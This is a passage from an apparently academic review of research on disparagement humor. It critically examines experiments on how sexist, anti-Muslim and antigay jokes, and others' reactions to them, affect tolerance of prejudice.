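Both the 2001 experiment and the budget experiment relied on mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In its simplest form it uses two equations:

N = a0 + aJ

R = c0 + cJ + bN

Some men read sexist jokes, and others are in a comparison group. The perceived norm is how tolerant of sexism a man thinks others are, and the jokes raise it by a. Among men who read the same material, a man's own tolerance differs by b for each point of difference in the perceived norm. The jokes' estimated effect on men's own tolerance through the perceived norm is a × b, and c is the rest of their effect. If a × b is clearly above zero and c is close to zero, the perceived norm appears to explain the whole effect.

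Because the researchers assign the jokes at random, they can treat differences in how tolerant men think others are as an effect of the jokes. But they did not randomly assign those beliefs about others, so they can't tell whether the beliefs affect men's own tolerance. A man who sees nothing wrong with the supervisor's behavior may assume that others agree with him. In that case his own tolerance produces the perceived norm, which is the reverse of the order the theory proposes.

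A third variable could also affect both ratings. For example, sexist jokes might make sexist men care less about seeming sexist. They would then admit more of their own tolerance and be less guarded when guessing what others think. Suppose the jokes raise this carelessness by one point, and each rating equals a man's carelessness plus random error. Suppose also that carelessness has a variance of 1 among men who read the same material, and the error in the norm rating has a variance of 0.25. Then a is 1 and b is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The analysis would attribute 80 percent of the jokes' effect to the perceived norm, although the norm has no effect in this example.

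Ford and Ferguson tested the full sequence, from jokes to mindset to norm to guilt, by combining the 2001 data with data from a pilot study. They found these links among men high in hostile sexism:

| Link | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Men took sexist jokes less seriously than sexist statements | −.47 | below .05 |
| Men who took the material less seriously thought others more tolerant | .40 | below .07 |
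| Men who thought others more tolerant expected less guilt and shame | −.51 | below .05 |

The tests had 24 degrees of freedom, which implies fewer than 30 men, and the link between mindset and norm was not significant at the usual .05 level. If the coefficients are standardized, the product of their absolute values is about .10. With two equal groups, the whole sequence would then make expected guilt and shame about a fifth of a standard deviation lower after jokes than after statements. An effect that small is hard to estimate from so few people. Ford and Ferguson found no other significant links, but they could easily have missed one in a sample this small.

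They also left the neutral jokes out of this analysis, so it can't show whether the sexist jokes made men more tolerant or the serious statements made them less so. Among men low in hostile sexism, the only significant link was between the perceived norm and guilt (−.21, p < .05), so less sexist men may also be influenced by what they think others accept. Ford and Ferguson call the analyses preliminary and say researchers need to design a study specifically to test the sequence.

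Experiments that changed what participants heard from others provide better evidence that norms can cause such responses. In 1994 Fletcher Blanchard and colleagues asked students how their college should respond to racist incidents. Some students first heard a person working with the researchers either condemn or condone the incidents. Compared with students who heard no opinion, those who heard the incidents condemned expressed stronger antiracist opinions, and those who heard them condoned expressed weaker ones. This shows that other people's views can affect what someone is willing to express, though a stated opinion is a much clearer signal than a joke.

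Ford, Ferguson and a colleague came closer to testing the theory itself in an experiment presented at a 2002 conference. Men read sexist or neutral humor, and half of them first completed a task that drew their attention to social norms. Among men high in hostile sexism, the task increased tolerance of a sexist event after sexist humor and tended to reduce it after neutral humor. We would expect this if these men follow whatever norm they think applies. If sexist jokes only made them more careless, there would be no obvious reason for the task to reduce their tolerance after neutral humor.

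Even so, the researchers changed how much attention the men paid to norms, not the norms they perceived. They could test the theory more directly by having sexist men read sexist or neutral jokes, then telling a random half of each group that the other participants strongly condemned the supervisor. If the perceived norm causes the effect, the sexist jokes should make little difference among the men told this.

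## Which groups the effect is found for

According to prejudiced norm theory, a joke changes what listeners think the people around them will accept. People already feel free to insult terrorists, so a joke about them changes little, and a joke about nurses is unlikely to convince anyone that colleagues would approve of mistreating nurses. Ford therefore expected disparagement humor to release prejudice only against groups whose standing in society is unsettled. He based this on the normative window model, which Crandall developed with several other psychologists.

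### Three positions in society

The model places groups according to how far society treats prejudice against them as justified, and how widely people agree about that. Nearly everyone accepts prejudice against terrorists and racists and condemns prejudice against nurses and firefighters. Because people agree so widely in both cases, a remark or a joke is unlikely to shift the norm. The model places women, Muslims and gay people between these extremes, in a region of normative ambiguity, where society neither fully accepts nor fully condemns prejudice against a group. Most people know they are not supposed to show prejudice against these groups, but not everyone agrees with the rule, so how much prejudice a person can show without disapproval depends on who else is present.

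In *Est-ce vraiment « juste une blague » ?*, a French doctoral thesis on disparagement humor, Facca (2023) points out that people mostly use the word "prejudice" for groups in this middle region. Someone who hates terrorists seems normal, and someone who hates blind children seems irrational rather than prejudiced. A group's position can also change. Researchers stopped studying prejudice against Irish and Italian Americans because it had declined so far, while prejudice against smokers has become more acceptable.

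People can disagree for decades about whether prejudice against a group is acceptable. *Not All Groups Are Equal* (Triplett, 2011), a master's thesis that Ford supervised, explains this with an idea from the sociologist Herbert Blumer. Writing about Black Americans in 1965, Blumer argued that a disadvantaged group gains civil rights first, then economic opportunity, and acceptance in personal relationships last, because laws have little control over whom people like. Until that acceptance comes, many people dislike a group that the law protects, and they have good reason to keep quiet about it.

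### What the model predicts

A joke can release prejudice against a group only if some listeners dislike the group, they normally hide that dislike, and the joke can change their idea of what others accept. People dislike terrorists but don't hide it. Few people dislike nurses, and a joke wouldn't convince those who do that others agree with them. Only groups for which people dispute whether prejudice is acceptable meet all three conditions.

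The model also predicts that if people are free to show their dislike of terrorists, those who dislike them most will treat them worst, whatever jokes they have just read. For a disputed group, prejudice should predict treatment only weakly after neutral jokes and more strongly after disparaging ones. In the regression equation for the interaction effect, terrorists should have a large b1 and a b3 near zero, while a disputed group should have a small b1 and a clearly positive b3.

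### A Muslim employee

In 2014 Ford and several colleagues published three experiments based on the model. In the first, 101 non-Muslim Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk rated how strongly they felt seven negative emotions toward Muslims, such as hostility, disgust and fear. They then imagined working with a group of salespeople at an expensive clothing store. In one version, the salespeople told five jokes, two of them about Muslims. In another, they made five serious remarks, two of them critical of Muslims or Islam. In the third, they told five neutral jokes.

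Participants next read that the manager had sent a new Muslim employee to clean the stockroom, refused to let her serve customers in a burqa, and told her to dress "more American". They imagined having done this themselves and rated how self-critical, ashamed and disappointed they would feel.

After the anti-Muslim jokes, participants higher in prejudice expected much less self-reproach (β = −.63, p < .001). Prejudice made no significant difference after the serious remarks (β = −.17) or the neutral jokes (β = −.07). The slope after the anti-Muslim jokes differed significantly from each of the other two, so Ford and his colleagues found the same interaction for Muslims as for women.

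Participants "higher in prejudice" had only moderate scores. The average rating was about 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 9, and someone one standard deviation above average scored about 5, the midpoint.

Another explanation is possible, because one of the jokes was about veiled women and the manager objected to a burqa. The joke may have made the garment itself seem ridiculous, without suggesting anything about what colleagues would tolerate. The serious remarks don't rule this out, because they criticized Islam's views of women and sexuality but didn't mention clothing.

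### The missing result for the perceived norm

Participants also estimated how offended by the manager's behavior, and how critical of it, others in the store would be. If the jokes led prejudiced participants to perceive a more tolerant norm, prejudice should have predicted perceived tolerance more strongly after the anti-Muslim jokes than in the other conditions. The relationship was not significantly stronger than after the serious remarks (p = .19) or the neutral jokes (p = .15).

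Taken separately, the slopes look more favorable to the theory. Prejudice predicted perceived tolerance after the anti-Muslim jokes (β = .49, p < .01) but not significantly after the serious remarks (β = .18) or the neutral jokes (β = .12). However, the relevant test is the direct comparison between slopes, because one can be significant and another not without the two being reliably different.

In a mediation analysis of the participants who had read the anti-Muslim jokes, Ford and his colleagues found that the perceived norm statistically accounted for part of the link between prejudice and lower self-reproach (95 percent confidence interval −0.58 to −0.06). But everyone in this analysis had read the same jokes, so it can't show that the jokes produced the norm.

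The result doesn't refute the theory either. The interaction coefficients for the norm (.15 and .18) were in the predicted direction and more than half as large as those for self-reproach (−.27 and −.25). An experiment with 101 people could easily miss an effect of that size. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that the jokes changed how prejudiced people judged themselves, but little evidence about why.

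### Muslim prisoners and terrorist prisoners

In the second experiment, 205 non-Muslim Americans read four jokes, supposedly to test them for another study. Depending on the condition, two jokes mocked Muslims, two mocked terrorists, or all four were neutral. The participants then played the role of a prison warden and decided how much access the men on a cellblock should have to ten things, including drinking water, fresh food, books and family visits. Half the participants were told that the prisoners belonged to a large Muslim community in Philadelphia, and the rest that they were known members of a local terrorist organization. In both versions, most of the prisoners had been convicted of theft and vandalism, and none of assault.

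Participants who were more prejudiced against Muslims gave Muslim prisoners less access, and this link was significantly stronger after anti-Muslim jokes (β = −.68) than after neutral ones (β = −.36). Ford and his colleagues suggest that the link appeared even after neutral jokes because people easily regard prisoners as deserving harsh treatment. Prejudice against terrorists did not significantly predict how participants treated terrorist prisoners, whichever jokes they read.

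The jokes about terrorists also affected how participants treated Muslims. Participants high in anti-Muslim prejudice treated Muslim prisoners more harshly after reading these jokes than after neutral ones (β = −.62 against −.36, p < .05). The researchers argue that people associate Muslims with terrorism, so a joke about terrorists indirectly belittles Muslims. But the jokes may only have primed that association, which a serious news report could also have done. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it included no serious statements about either group.

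As Facca recounts, the 2014 paper concludes that a joke about terrorists is "just a joke", but its second experiment contradicts this if Muslims bear the consequences.

### A gay student group and a "racist" one

The third experiment, which Triplett reported in his thesis, used decisions that students believed could have real consequences. The published version covers 162 White heterosexual students at Western Carolina University. After rating their feelings toward gay people and racists, they read six jokes. Depending on the condition, four of the jokes mocked gay men, four mocked racists, or all six were neutral. The students then divided $21,600 of budget cuts among four student organizations and were told that the university would consider their recommendations. One of the four was either a gay and lesbian association or the "Southern Heritage Student Association", which the researchers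 used as the racist group.

Students higher in antigay prejudice cut more from the gay association's budget after antigay jokes (β = .61, p < .001). Prejudice was only weakly linked to the cuts after the antiracist jokes (β = .13) and the neutral ones (β = .10). In a pretest, other participants rated each set of jokes about 3 out of 9 for funniness on average, so the effect doesn't seem to require much amusement.

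The table shows how strongly prejudice against each group predicted how participants treated that group. A negative slope in the first two experiments, or a positive slope in the third, means that more prejudiced participants were harsher.

| Group judged | Jokes about that group | Jokes about the other group | Neutral jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim employee | −.63 | not tested | −.07 |
| Muslim prisoners | −.68 | −.62 | −.36 |
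| Terrorist prisoners | .12 | −.12 | −.13 |
| Gay association | .61 | .13 | .10 |
| "Racist" association | .30 | −.12 | .12 |

In the third experiment, antigay jokes affected the treatment of the gay association more than that of the racist one (p = .05 on the main statistical test). Nearly any theory would predict this, since the jokes were about gay men. To test the model, researchers need to know whether antigay jokes harmed the gay association more than antiracist jokes harmed the racist one. The slopes for these two effects are .61 and .30. If we treat them as correlations among about 27 students each, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The antiracist jokes may therefore have had a smaller effect that the experiment could not detect.

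### Gay men and politicians in Chile

In *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice*, Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford (2019) tested the model with two studies in Chile. In the first, residents of Santiago placed gay men in the disputed region but regarded prejudice against politicians as completely acceptable.

In the second study, participants read disparaging jokes, serious disparaging comments or neither. They considered prejudice against gay men more acceptable after reading jokes about gay men than in the other two conditions. Jokes about politicians did not make prejudice against politicians seem more acceptable.

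The comparison with serious comments suggests that the humor mattered when its targets were gay men, but the result for politicians is harder to interpret. If people already consider a prejudice completely acceptable, their ratings have little room to rise, even if the jokes had an effect. A decision about money or punishment would give participants more room to respond.

Jokes about gay men also made prejudice against other disputed groups seem more acceptable, even though the jokes didn't mention them. In the prison experiment, a stereotype connected terrorists with Muslims. In Chile, listeners may have concluded more generally that the people around them don't mind prejudice. If so, a study that measures only how people treat the group in the joke will underestimate the harm.

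### Measuring a group's position beforehand

A defender of the model could explain any result by choosing the group's region afterwards. If jokes about obese people had no effect, the defender could say that society still accepts prejudice against them, or, if the jokes did have an effect, that the prejudice had come into dispute. Researchers can test the model only if they place each group in a region before they see how people respond to the jokes.

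Ford and his colleagues gave independent reasons for their choice of groups in the 2014 experiments. They cited national polls in which 80 percent of Americans thought Muslims were unfairly singled out for discrimination. The share who believed that Islam encourages violence rose from 14 percent in 2002 to 33 percent in 2006, and the share who considered homosexuality morally acceptable rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 56 percent in 2011. These figures make it plausible that both groups were in dispute. However, the polls measured what people thought of the groups, not how acceptable they considered prejudice against them.

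Researchers can directly measure how acceptable people find prejudice against a group, as Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford did in Santiago. Psychologists writing in the science magazine Undark describe a study in which participants rated their own feelings toward 105 groups, including feminists, lazy people and drunk drivers. Other participants rated how acceptable it was to feel negatively about each group, and the two sets of ratings matched almost perfectly.

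This lets researchers place many groups in advance. But if the groups people dislike most are nearly always those they may openly dislike, it is hard to tell whether jokes about them have less effect because the prejudice is acceptable or because the dislike is already strong. Researchers could look for the few groups for which acceptability and strength of dislike differ. They would also need to report how much raters disagreed about each group, because the model defines the disputed region partly by a lack of agreement, which an average can hide.

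The "racist" student association shows why such measurements matter. Its description said that it served the "political and social advancement of White people" but did not call it racist. On average, students assigned it 28 percent of the cuts, slightly more than an equal share of 25 percent and less than the gay association's 30 percent. Students who disliked racists more did not make significantly larger cuts to it, as we would expect if people were free to express their dislike of racists. Many students probably didn't see the association as a group of racists, in which case the experiment did not test the region of accepted prejudice.

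### Whether uniform dislike hides an effect

Participants in the prison experiment disliked terrorists almost uniformly. Their average rating was 7.92 out of 9, with a standard deviation of 1.02, compared with 1.94 for Muslims. Ford and his colleagues acknowledged that this lack of variation, which statisticians call range restriction, could have hidden an effect. If nearly everyone is equally prejudiced, it is hard to find out what a difference in prejudice would do.

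We can estimate how serious the problem was. The *t*-value for a slope, which measures how clearly it stands out from chance, is roughly

t = b × s × √n / σ

where b is the slope, s is the spread of prejudice, n is the number of people, and σ is the variation in their decisions that prejudice doesn't explain. If everything else stays the same, t shrinks in proportion to the spread. The spread for terrorists was 0.53 times that for Muslims.

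The experiment could have missed an effect on terrorists as strong as the one on Muslims. For Muslims, the difference between the slopes after anti-Muslim and neutral jokes had a t-value of 3.18. If jokes about terrorists had exactly the same effect on terrorist prisoners as jokes about Muslims had on Muslim prisoners, the t-value with the narrower spread would be about 1.7, below the roughly 2 that usually counts as significant.

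The narrow spread doesn't fully explain the result, though. The slope for Muslims after anti-Muslim jokes had a t-value of 5.57, which would fall only to about 2.9 with a spread that narrow. If participants had been free to express their dislike of terrorists, a link of that strength should still have been visible, but the slopes for terrorists were close to zero in all three conditions. The warden task may be the reason, since even people who loathe terrorists may think that prisoners convicted of theft should have drinking water.

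Students' feelings toward racists varied much more, so studying jokes about racists seemed to be a way around the problem. But the average feeling was near the middle of the scale, which is odd for a group that nearly everyone is supposed to condemn. Researchers could avoid relying on variation in prejudice by comparing how people treat a group, on average, after disparaging and neutral jokes, using a measure that leaves room for treatment to get worse.

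The evidence that jokes can release prejudice against groups when people disagree about whether that prejudice is acceptable is stronger than the evidence that jokes can't release prejudice against other groups. Ford and his colleagues haven't tested jokes about groups when nearly everyone condemns prejudice against them, as the 2014 paper acknowledges. According to Facca, only that paper and the Chilean one had tested the model with jokes by 2023.

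### Other differences between the groups

Women, Muslims and gay people differ from terrorists, racists and politicians in more than how acceptable prejudice against them is. The last three groups are defined by what their members do or believe, and listeners may treat a joke about them as criticism of their conduct. Politicians also have power. Facca discusses social dominance theory, which explains attitudes by how groups rank in society. On this view, a joke about a low-ranking group helps to justify its position, while a joke about a powerful group challenges that group's position. This could explain the Chilean results without appealing to normative ambiguity.

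The jokes about terrorists and Muslims also differed in more than the group they named. Facca addressed this problem in seven experiments with 1,437 participants, using the same humorous material for two groups that share a stereotype. For example, politicians and people of North African origin are both stereotyped as dishonest, and men and women are both the subject of jokes about stupidity. The target was a major influence on how people perceived the humor, more so than the material or the participants' own group. Facca measured reactions to the jokes rather than later tolerance of discrimination, but researchers could use the same method to test the model.

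### Different countries and communities

People may disagree about whether prejudice against a group is acceptable in one country but agree in another. Where nearly everyone openly condemns gay people, the model groups gay men with terrorists and predicts that jokes will make little difference, because people would already be treating gay men badly without a joke to release their prejudice. The model predicts an equally small effect where almost everyone condemns antigay prejudice, so a failure to find an effect is little evidence of how well a group is treated.

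Triplett finished his thesis in March 2011, when American opinion about gay people was changing quickly, so the result may also not hold for students at the same university now.

Even within one country, people disagree about what others will accept. Alvarez-Benjumea, Winter and Zhang (2024), in *Norms of prejudice*, analyzed 79,021 ratings in which about 4,600 Americans judged how offensive most people would find prejudiced statements. Compared with other respondents, White Republicans expected less disapproval of statements about Muslims, Hispanics and LGBTQ+ people and more disapproval of statements about White people. They differed little from others on statements about women, Asian people, the elderly and people with disabilities.

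The larger gaps were only about 0.3 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, there would be about a 58 percent chance that a randomly chosen White Republican expected less disapproval of an anti-Muslim statement than a randomly chosen other respondent. Party membership would therefore poorly predict what one person thinks others will accept.

The survey also suggests a way to test whether the effect depends on a group's status or on normative ambiguity. White people have high status in the United States, but Americans disagree about how much others condemn prejudice against White people. Jokes about White people should therefore release hostility among those who already resent them if the effect depends on normative ambiguity, but not if jokes release prejudice only against low-status groups.

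In The Conversation, Ford extends his account to Black Americans, arguing that many White people hold negative feelings that conflict with their idea of themselves as fair. The 2014 experiments did not test this extension. Mixed feelings within one person also differ from disagreement between people, although the model uses both to explain why a group is in dispute. A listener can have mixed feelings about a group and still know what his colleagues would condemn, and a joke would then do less to change the norm he perceives.

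Online, the people whose approval matters may be the members of one forum rather than the whole country. On a forum where everybody openly despises Muslims, regular members would learn little from another anti-Muslim joke. Under the model, the joke should have more effect where members disagree, or on a newcomer who is still working out what the others accept.

Communities may also differ in whether they take a joke lightly. Buie, Ford and colleagues (2022), in *Where's your sense of humor?*, found in two experiments with 449 people that political identity affected how participants evaluated disparaging memes that violated different moral principles. The same meme might therefore make prejudice seem acceptable in one community and provoke objections in another, even if dislike of the mocked group is equally common in both.

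## How laughter, comments and objections change the signal

Other people's reactions to a joke are better evidence of what they think than the joke itself. If three colleagues laugh at a joke about Muslims, a prejudiced listener has some reason to think they wouldn't mind if he treated a Muslim customer badly, but an objection from one of them would give him reason to doubt it. Prejudiced norm theory predicts that such reactions matter, because a joke creates a shared understanding only when listeners go along with it. The newsroom experiment couldn't test this because the imagined colleagues laughed at both the sexist and the neutral jokes.

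Other researchers have varied the reactions directly, but few measured tolerance of discrimination. Most recorded how funny participants found a joke, how they rated it in public, or whether they objected to it. A person can dislike a joke and say nothing, or object to a joke about women and still excuse a supervisor who belittles a female employee.

### Whose laughter counts

In a 2005 experiment by Michael Platow and his colleagues, participants listened to recorded jokes. Some heard laughter that they were told came from fellow students, some heard laughter that they were told came from members of a political party they didn't identify with, and some heard no laughter. Thomas, McGarty and colleagues report in *‘That’s Not Funny!’ Standing Up Against Disparaging Humor* that participants who believed fellow students were laughing smiled and laughed more, and found the jokes funnier, than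 the other two groups. If people judge norms in the same way, a viewer would learn less about what his own circle accepts from a studio audience's laughter than from one friend's laugh.

In *It's funny if the group says so*, Argüello Gutiérrez, Carretero-Dios and colleagues (2018) gave 195 participants either neutral jokes or jokes that disparaged their own group, and told them that the group either favored or rejected the humor. Participants found the jokes funnier when the group favored them. Their ratings of the disparaging and neutral jokes differed when the group rejected the humor, but did not differ significantly when the group favored it.

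Among participants who read the disparaging jokes, those who thought their group approved were also more willing to accept the stereotypes as realistic and representative of the group. In most experiments on listeners, by contrast, jokes alone did not change stereotypes. Because the participants were members of the group, it is hard to call the change a release of hostility. They may have reasoned that a stereotype their own group laughs at must have some truth in it, or they may have given the answers they thought the group wanted.

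### Approving and disapproving comments

*When everyone is laughing at anti-Asian meme*, by the communication researcher Bingbing Zhang, is the study that comes closest to measuring tolerance. Participants saw memes that disparaged Asians, with user comments that either endorsed or disapproved of the disparagement. Compared with participants who saw disapproving comments, those who saw endorsing comments were more accepting of prejudice against Asians, more willing to share such memes, and less supportive of Asians as a minority group.

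The memes also increased acceptance of prejudice and willingness to share. Their effect on acceptance was stronger among people who already had negative attitudes toward Asians, as prejudiced norm theory predicts. The comments, but not the memes, had a significant effect on support for Asians.

A comparison between endorsing and disapproving comments can't show whether endorsement made people more accepting, disapproval made them less accepting, or both. Blanchard's 1994 experiment on racist incidents at a college also included students who heard no opinion, and both condoning and condemning remarks had an effect. An endorsing comment may also add an insult of its own, so people who read several of them could have seen more disparagement as well as more approval.

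Comments can influence what people express even without a joke. In 2015 Mark Hsueh, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Sanna Malinen reported that people who read prejudiced comments under an online article wrote more prejudiced comments themselves. This fits the idea that comments convey a norm, although the participants could have just copied the tone of the discussion. The comments in Zhang's study might also have had the same effect under a serious post, so the humor may have contributed little to that part of the result.

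### Angry and amused viewers

Thomas and colleagues ran three experiments, with 95, 220 and 213 people, on mock websites where participants could rate and comment on posts as on social media. One post in each experiment was a joke about gay men. Some participants saw mostly angry comments and low ratings from earlier users, others saw mostly amused comments and high ratings, and a third group saw no reactions because they were supposedly the first to view the joke. The researchers mixed in a few comments of the opposite kind to make the discussions realistic.

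In the first experiment, people on an Australian university campus watched a comedian's routine about gay men. They gave it an average of 2.17 stars out of 10 when others' reactions were angry, and 3.90 both when reactions were amused and when there were none. A thumbs-down was also more common with angry reactions (73 percent, against 58 percent with amused reactions and 56 percent with none), but this difference was not significant. Participants' reported enjoyment of the clip did not differ significantly either. The angry comments may therefore have changed what people were willing to show on the site more than what they felt, although with about 30 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in enjoyment.

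About 43 percent of participants wrote a critical comment when others were angry, 41 percent when others were mostly amused, and 16 percent when there were no reactions (p = .052). Thomas and colleagues suggest that the few angry comments among the amused ones were enough to break the impression that everyone agreed. That would be encouraging, since one or two objectors are easier to find than a majority, but critical comments did not become more common in the later experiments, which also included a few angry comments among the amused ones.

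In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the clip with a meme suggesting that gay men dress well because they have spent so long in the closet. This removed the sound of a live audience laughing, which could have competed with the comments. In the third experiment, they showed half the participants the same meme and the other half the same picture with a serious remark that gay men hide their sexuality for years and are obsessed with fashion.

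| Percentage of participants | Mostly angry reactions | No reactions | Mostly amused reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, joke: thumbs-down | 44 | 33 | 23 |
| Second experiment, joke: approving comment | 49 | 62 | 70 |
| Third experiment, joke: thumbs-down | 26 | 36 | 21 |
| Third experiment, joke: approving comment | 54 | 59 | 79 |
| Third experiment, serious remark: thumbs-down | 91 | 90 | 73 |
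| Third experiment, serious remark: approving comment | 8 | 6 | 14 |

In every row, people were more approving when others were amused than when others were angry. It is less clear whether angry reactions lowered approval compared with no reactions. Participants gave the joke a thumbs-down more often with angry reactions than with none in the second experiment, but less often in the third. Amusement had the more consistent effect, which suggests that visible laughter may encourage people to join in more reliably than visible anger discourages them.

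In the third experiment, whether the post was a joke mattered far more than how others reacted to it. At most 36 percent of participants gave the joke a thumbs-down, compared with at least 73 percent for the serious remark. But the two differed in more than humor, because the joke contains a compliment about how gay men dress and the serious version turns it into a complaint. Thomas and colleagues had expected others' reactions to matter more for a joke, because people are less sure how to take one. But angry reactions prompted objections to the serious remark about as much as to the joke.

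In the second experiment, participants rated their feelings about the meme before they saw anyone else's reaction. When others were amused, participants who were angry about the meme objected less strongly and were more likely to write something approving than when nobody had reacted. Laughter may therefore silence some people who would otherwise have objected, and later viewers would see more agreement than there is.

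There was also weak evidence of a backlash. People who found the meme very funny said they enjoyed it somewhat more when others were angry than when there were no reactions (p = .08), which Thomas and colleagues compare to the pleasure of trolling. If this effect is real, an angry comment could make a joke more attractive to the listeners most likely to go along with it. But highly amused participants also wrote stronger objections when others were angry, which is evidence against a backlash. The researchers tested many combinations of feelings and reactions, so some of these results are probably due to chance.

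After each experiment, participants also answered questions about their prejudice toward gay people. In the first two experiments, prejudice did not differ significantly between the conditions. In the third, participants who saw the joke with amused reactions averaged 3.41 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.96 for those who saw it with angry reactions and 2.53 for those who saw it with none. After the serious remark, however, participants who saw amused reactions scored lowest, at 2.32. In the second experiment, the same joke with the same kinds of reactions had produced similar averages (2.97, 2.74 and 2.93). Since prejudice was also one of seven additional measures in the third experiment, the result is weak evidence that laughter released prejudice.

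None of the three experiments measured prejudice beforehand, so they can't show whether other people's reactions matter more to prejudiced viewers.

### Silence in a private chat group

The largest experiment on reactions to disparagement humor found no significant effect of how many group members commented on a racist meme. In *Should I speak or should I go?*, Josupeit (2026) asked 1,090 German-speaking adults to imagine being in a chat group for a birthday party. In one version, the host was a close friend and the participant knew almost everyone in the group. In the other, the host was a new colleague, and the participant knew nobody and couldn't attend. Members of the group shared two harmless memes and then a racist one that likened African children to apes. Depending on the condition, nobody, two people or all four of the others commented on it.

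Participants rated how likely they would be to comment openly, from 1 to 7:

| What the others did | Group of strangers | Group of friends |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody commented | 3.46 | 4.44 |
| Half commented | 3.47 | 4.45 |
| Everyone commented | 3.62 | 4.63 |

People were about one point more willing to comment among friends than among strangers (p < .001), but whether anyone else had commented made little difference (p = .567). If the conditions were about equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between "everyone" and "nobody" runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5 points, so a large effect of others' comments is unlikely.

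This doesn't contradict the effect of endorsing comments in Zhang's study, because Josupeit varied whether people commented and deliberately kept their opinions vague. One member found the meme harsh, another thought it wasn't meant badly, a third called it dark humor, and the last disliked it but added that everyone is different. A participant reading these comments would learn that people in the group talk about such memes (a descriptive norm), but little about whether they approve of them (the injunctive norm that prejudiced norm theory is about).

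Experiments in which other people took a clearer position have had mixed results. In 2018 Larissa Leonhard and her colleagues found that others' interventions did not significantly affect whether participants intended to argue against hate speech on Facebook. But in a 2024 experiment with simulated WhatsApp chats, which Josupeit also describes, participants were almost twice as likely to go along with aggressive behavior when others had replied aggressively as when the replies were friendly or humorous.

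Duchscherer and Dovidio (2016), in *When Memes Are Mean*, showed that it can matter who objects. White participants commented on a meme that derogated Asians after seeing either a neutral comment or an objection. They objected more often if someone of unstated race had objected first, but not if an Asian person had. They may have assumed that the commenter of unstated race was White, and people seem to follow their own group more readily, as in Platow's experiment with laughter. They may also have dismissed the Asian commenter as too personally involved. Either way, an objection from a member of the targeted group may be less likely to encourage others to object.

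Participants who supported stereotyping were less likely to object and found the memes more socially acceptable, especially when the meme was humorous. This resembles the interaction effect in Ford's experiments, although Duchscherer and Dovidio measured how acceptable people found the meme rather than discrimination.

Participants in Josupeit's experiment were asked how willing they were to comment, but not what they would write, so their answers don't directly measure willingness to object. Many probably had an objection in mind, because those who found the others' reactions more acceptable were less inclined to comment. The situation was also imagined, and the group of friends differed from the group of strangers in several ways. For example, only participants in the group of friends expected to see the others within days.

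Participants were much more likely to say they would leave the group of strangers than the group of friends, by about 1.5 points on the same scale. If people do this in practice, some of those who dislike a racist meme will leave without objecting, and those who stay may take the silence for approval. This resembles pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone privately disapproves but infers from the others' silence that nobody else does. A prejudiced member could therefore perceive a tolerant norm even if nobody laughed. Josupeit didn't ask participants what they thought the group would accept, so this remains a conjecture.

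### Objecting seriously or with a joke

People often stay silent because they don't see a joke as sexist. *What Did He Mean by that?* (Mallett, Ford and Woodzicka, 2016) reports two experiments, with 195 and 134 women. Each woman received a sexist remark by instant message, worded seriously or as a joke, and the researchers recorded how she replied. The remark seemed less sexist when it was worded as a joke, and women who thought the sender was less sexist confronted him less.

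In the second experiment, women who saw the sender as less sexist were also more tolerant of sexist behavior toward another woman and of sexual harassment in general. These indirect effects appeared only among women who at least moderately endorsed hostile sexism. This connects failing to object with tolerance but doesn't show that objecting makes anyone less tolerant. A woman who thinks a joke is harmless has no reason to object to it, and the same opinion may lead her to excuse later behavior. Persuading her to object out of politeness might leave that opinion unchanged.

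A target's reaction to a joke can change how onlookers see both the joker and the target. In *Don't laugh it off*, participants watched videos of a man telling sexist jokes to a woman whose reaction was amused, openly offended, ambiguous, or silently disapproving. Her silent disapproval seemed to make viewers think worse of the man in one study and better of her in another. But people can think badly of a joker and still believe that his coworkers like his jokes.

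*The Individual and Social Benefits of Confronting Sexism with Humor* comes closer to testing the theory, because the researchers measured how sexist participants thought the group's norms were. Across three experiments with 495 people in several countries, they compared humorous confrontation, serious confrontation, no confrontation and a condition with no information about what happened next. Participants read scenarios, watched videos of small groups or took part in real text chats. The researchers had predicted that confrontation would make the group's norms seem less sexist, but neither kind reliably did so.

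This result counts most against the hope that an objection cancels the signal in a joke. It is not conclusive, because the 495 participants were split across three experiments with four conditions each, or about 40 people per condition. Comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. There may also be a good reason for the result. When one person objects to a sexist remark, onlookers learn that she disapproves, but also that someone in the group felt free to make the remark. Unless others support her, onlookers may reasonably conclude that the group is divided.

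Humorous confrontation had other benefits. In all three experiments, it repaired the threat to women's standing and kept the group together, and the man who had made the sexist remark kept his status. His keeping it could be a disadvantage if the aim is to change the norm, because onlookers then have little reason to think the remark was unacceptable.

Findings differ on whether a humorous reply works as well on the offender as a serious one. Woodzicka, Mallett and Melchiori (2020) had 164 people read a scenario about a man who told sexist jokes, and found that humorous confrontation seemed about as effective as serious confrontation, with fewer drawbacks for the person using it. The same researchers later tested men's actual behavior in *Men’s responses to being confronted for sexism with and without humor* (Melchiori, Mallett and Woodzicka, 2025). A man or a woman confronted male students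 in a laboratory for something sexist they had just done. After a serious confrontation, the men used fewer stereotypes, apologized more and denied less than after a humorous one or none at all. They also reacted more negatively to people who confronted them with humor, the opposite of what the scenario study had suggested.

People are evidently poor at predicting how they would react to a humorous rebuke. This is a reason to give the laboratory result more weight and to be cautious about other studies that rely on imagined situations, including Josupeit's. A humorous reply may also weaken its own message. If listeners take a joke about women as a sign that sexism isn't serious, a joke in reply does little to correct that impression.

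### Jokes against prejudice that misfire

Some jokes attack prejudice themselves, without anyone having to object. If disparaging jokes signal that prejudice is acceptable, these subversive jokes should signal that it isn't. Saucier, Strain and colleagues (2018), in *What do you call a Black guy who flies a plane?*, tested both predictions in three studies. Participants encountered riddles that disparaged Black people, riddles that confronted prejudice or neutral riddles. The researchers then measured how much prejudice participants expressed.

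The riddle in the title is an example of confrontational humor. It begins like a racist joke, but the answer is that the man is a pilot, with a rebuke to the listener for expecting something worse. The joke works only if the listener has thought of a stereotype, or at least realized that one was coming. A listener who gets the point may be embarrassed by what he expected, but one who misses it has still heard the beginning of a racist joke and perhaps seen others laugh at it.

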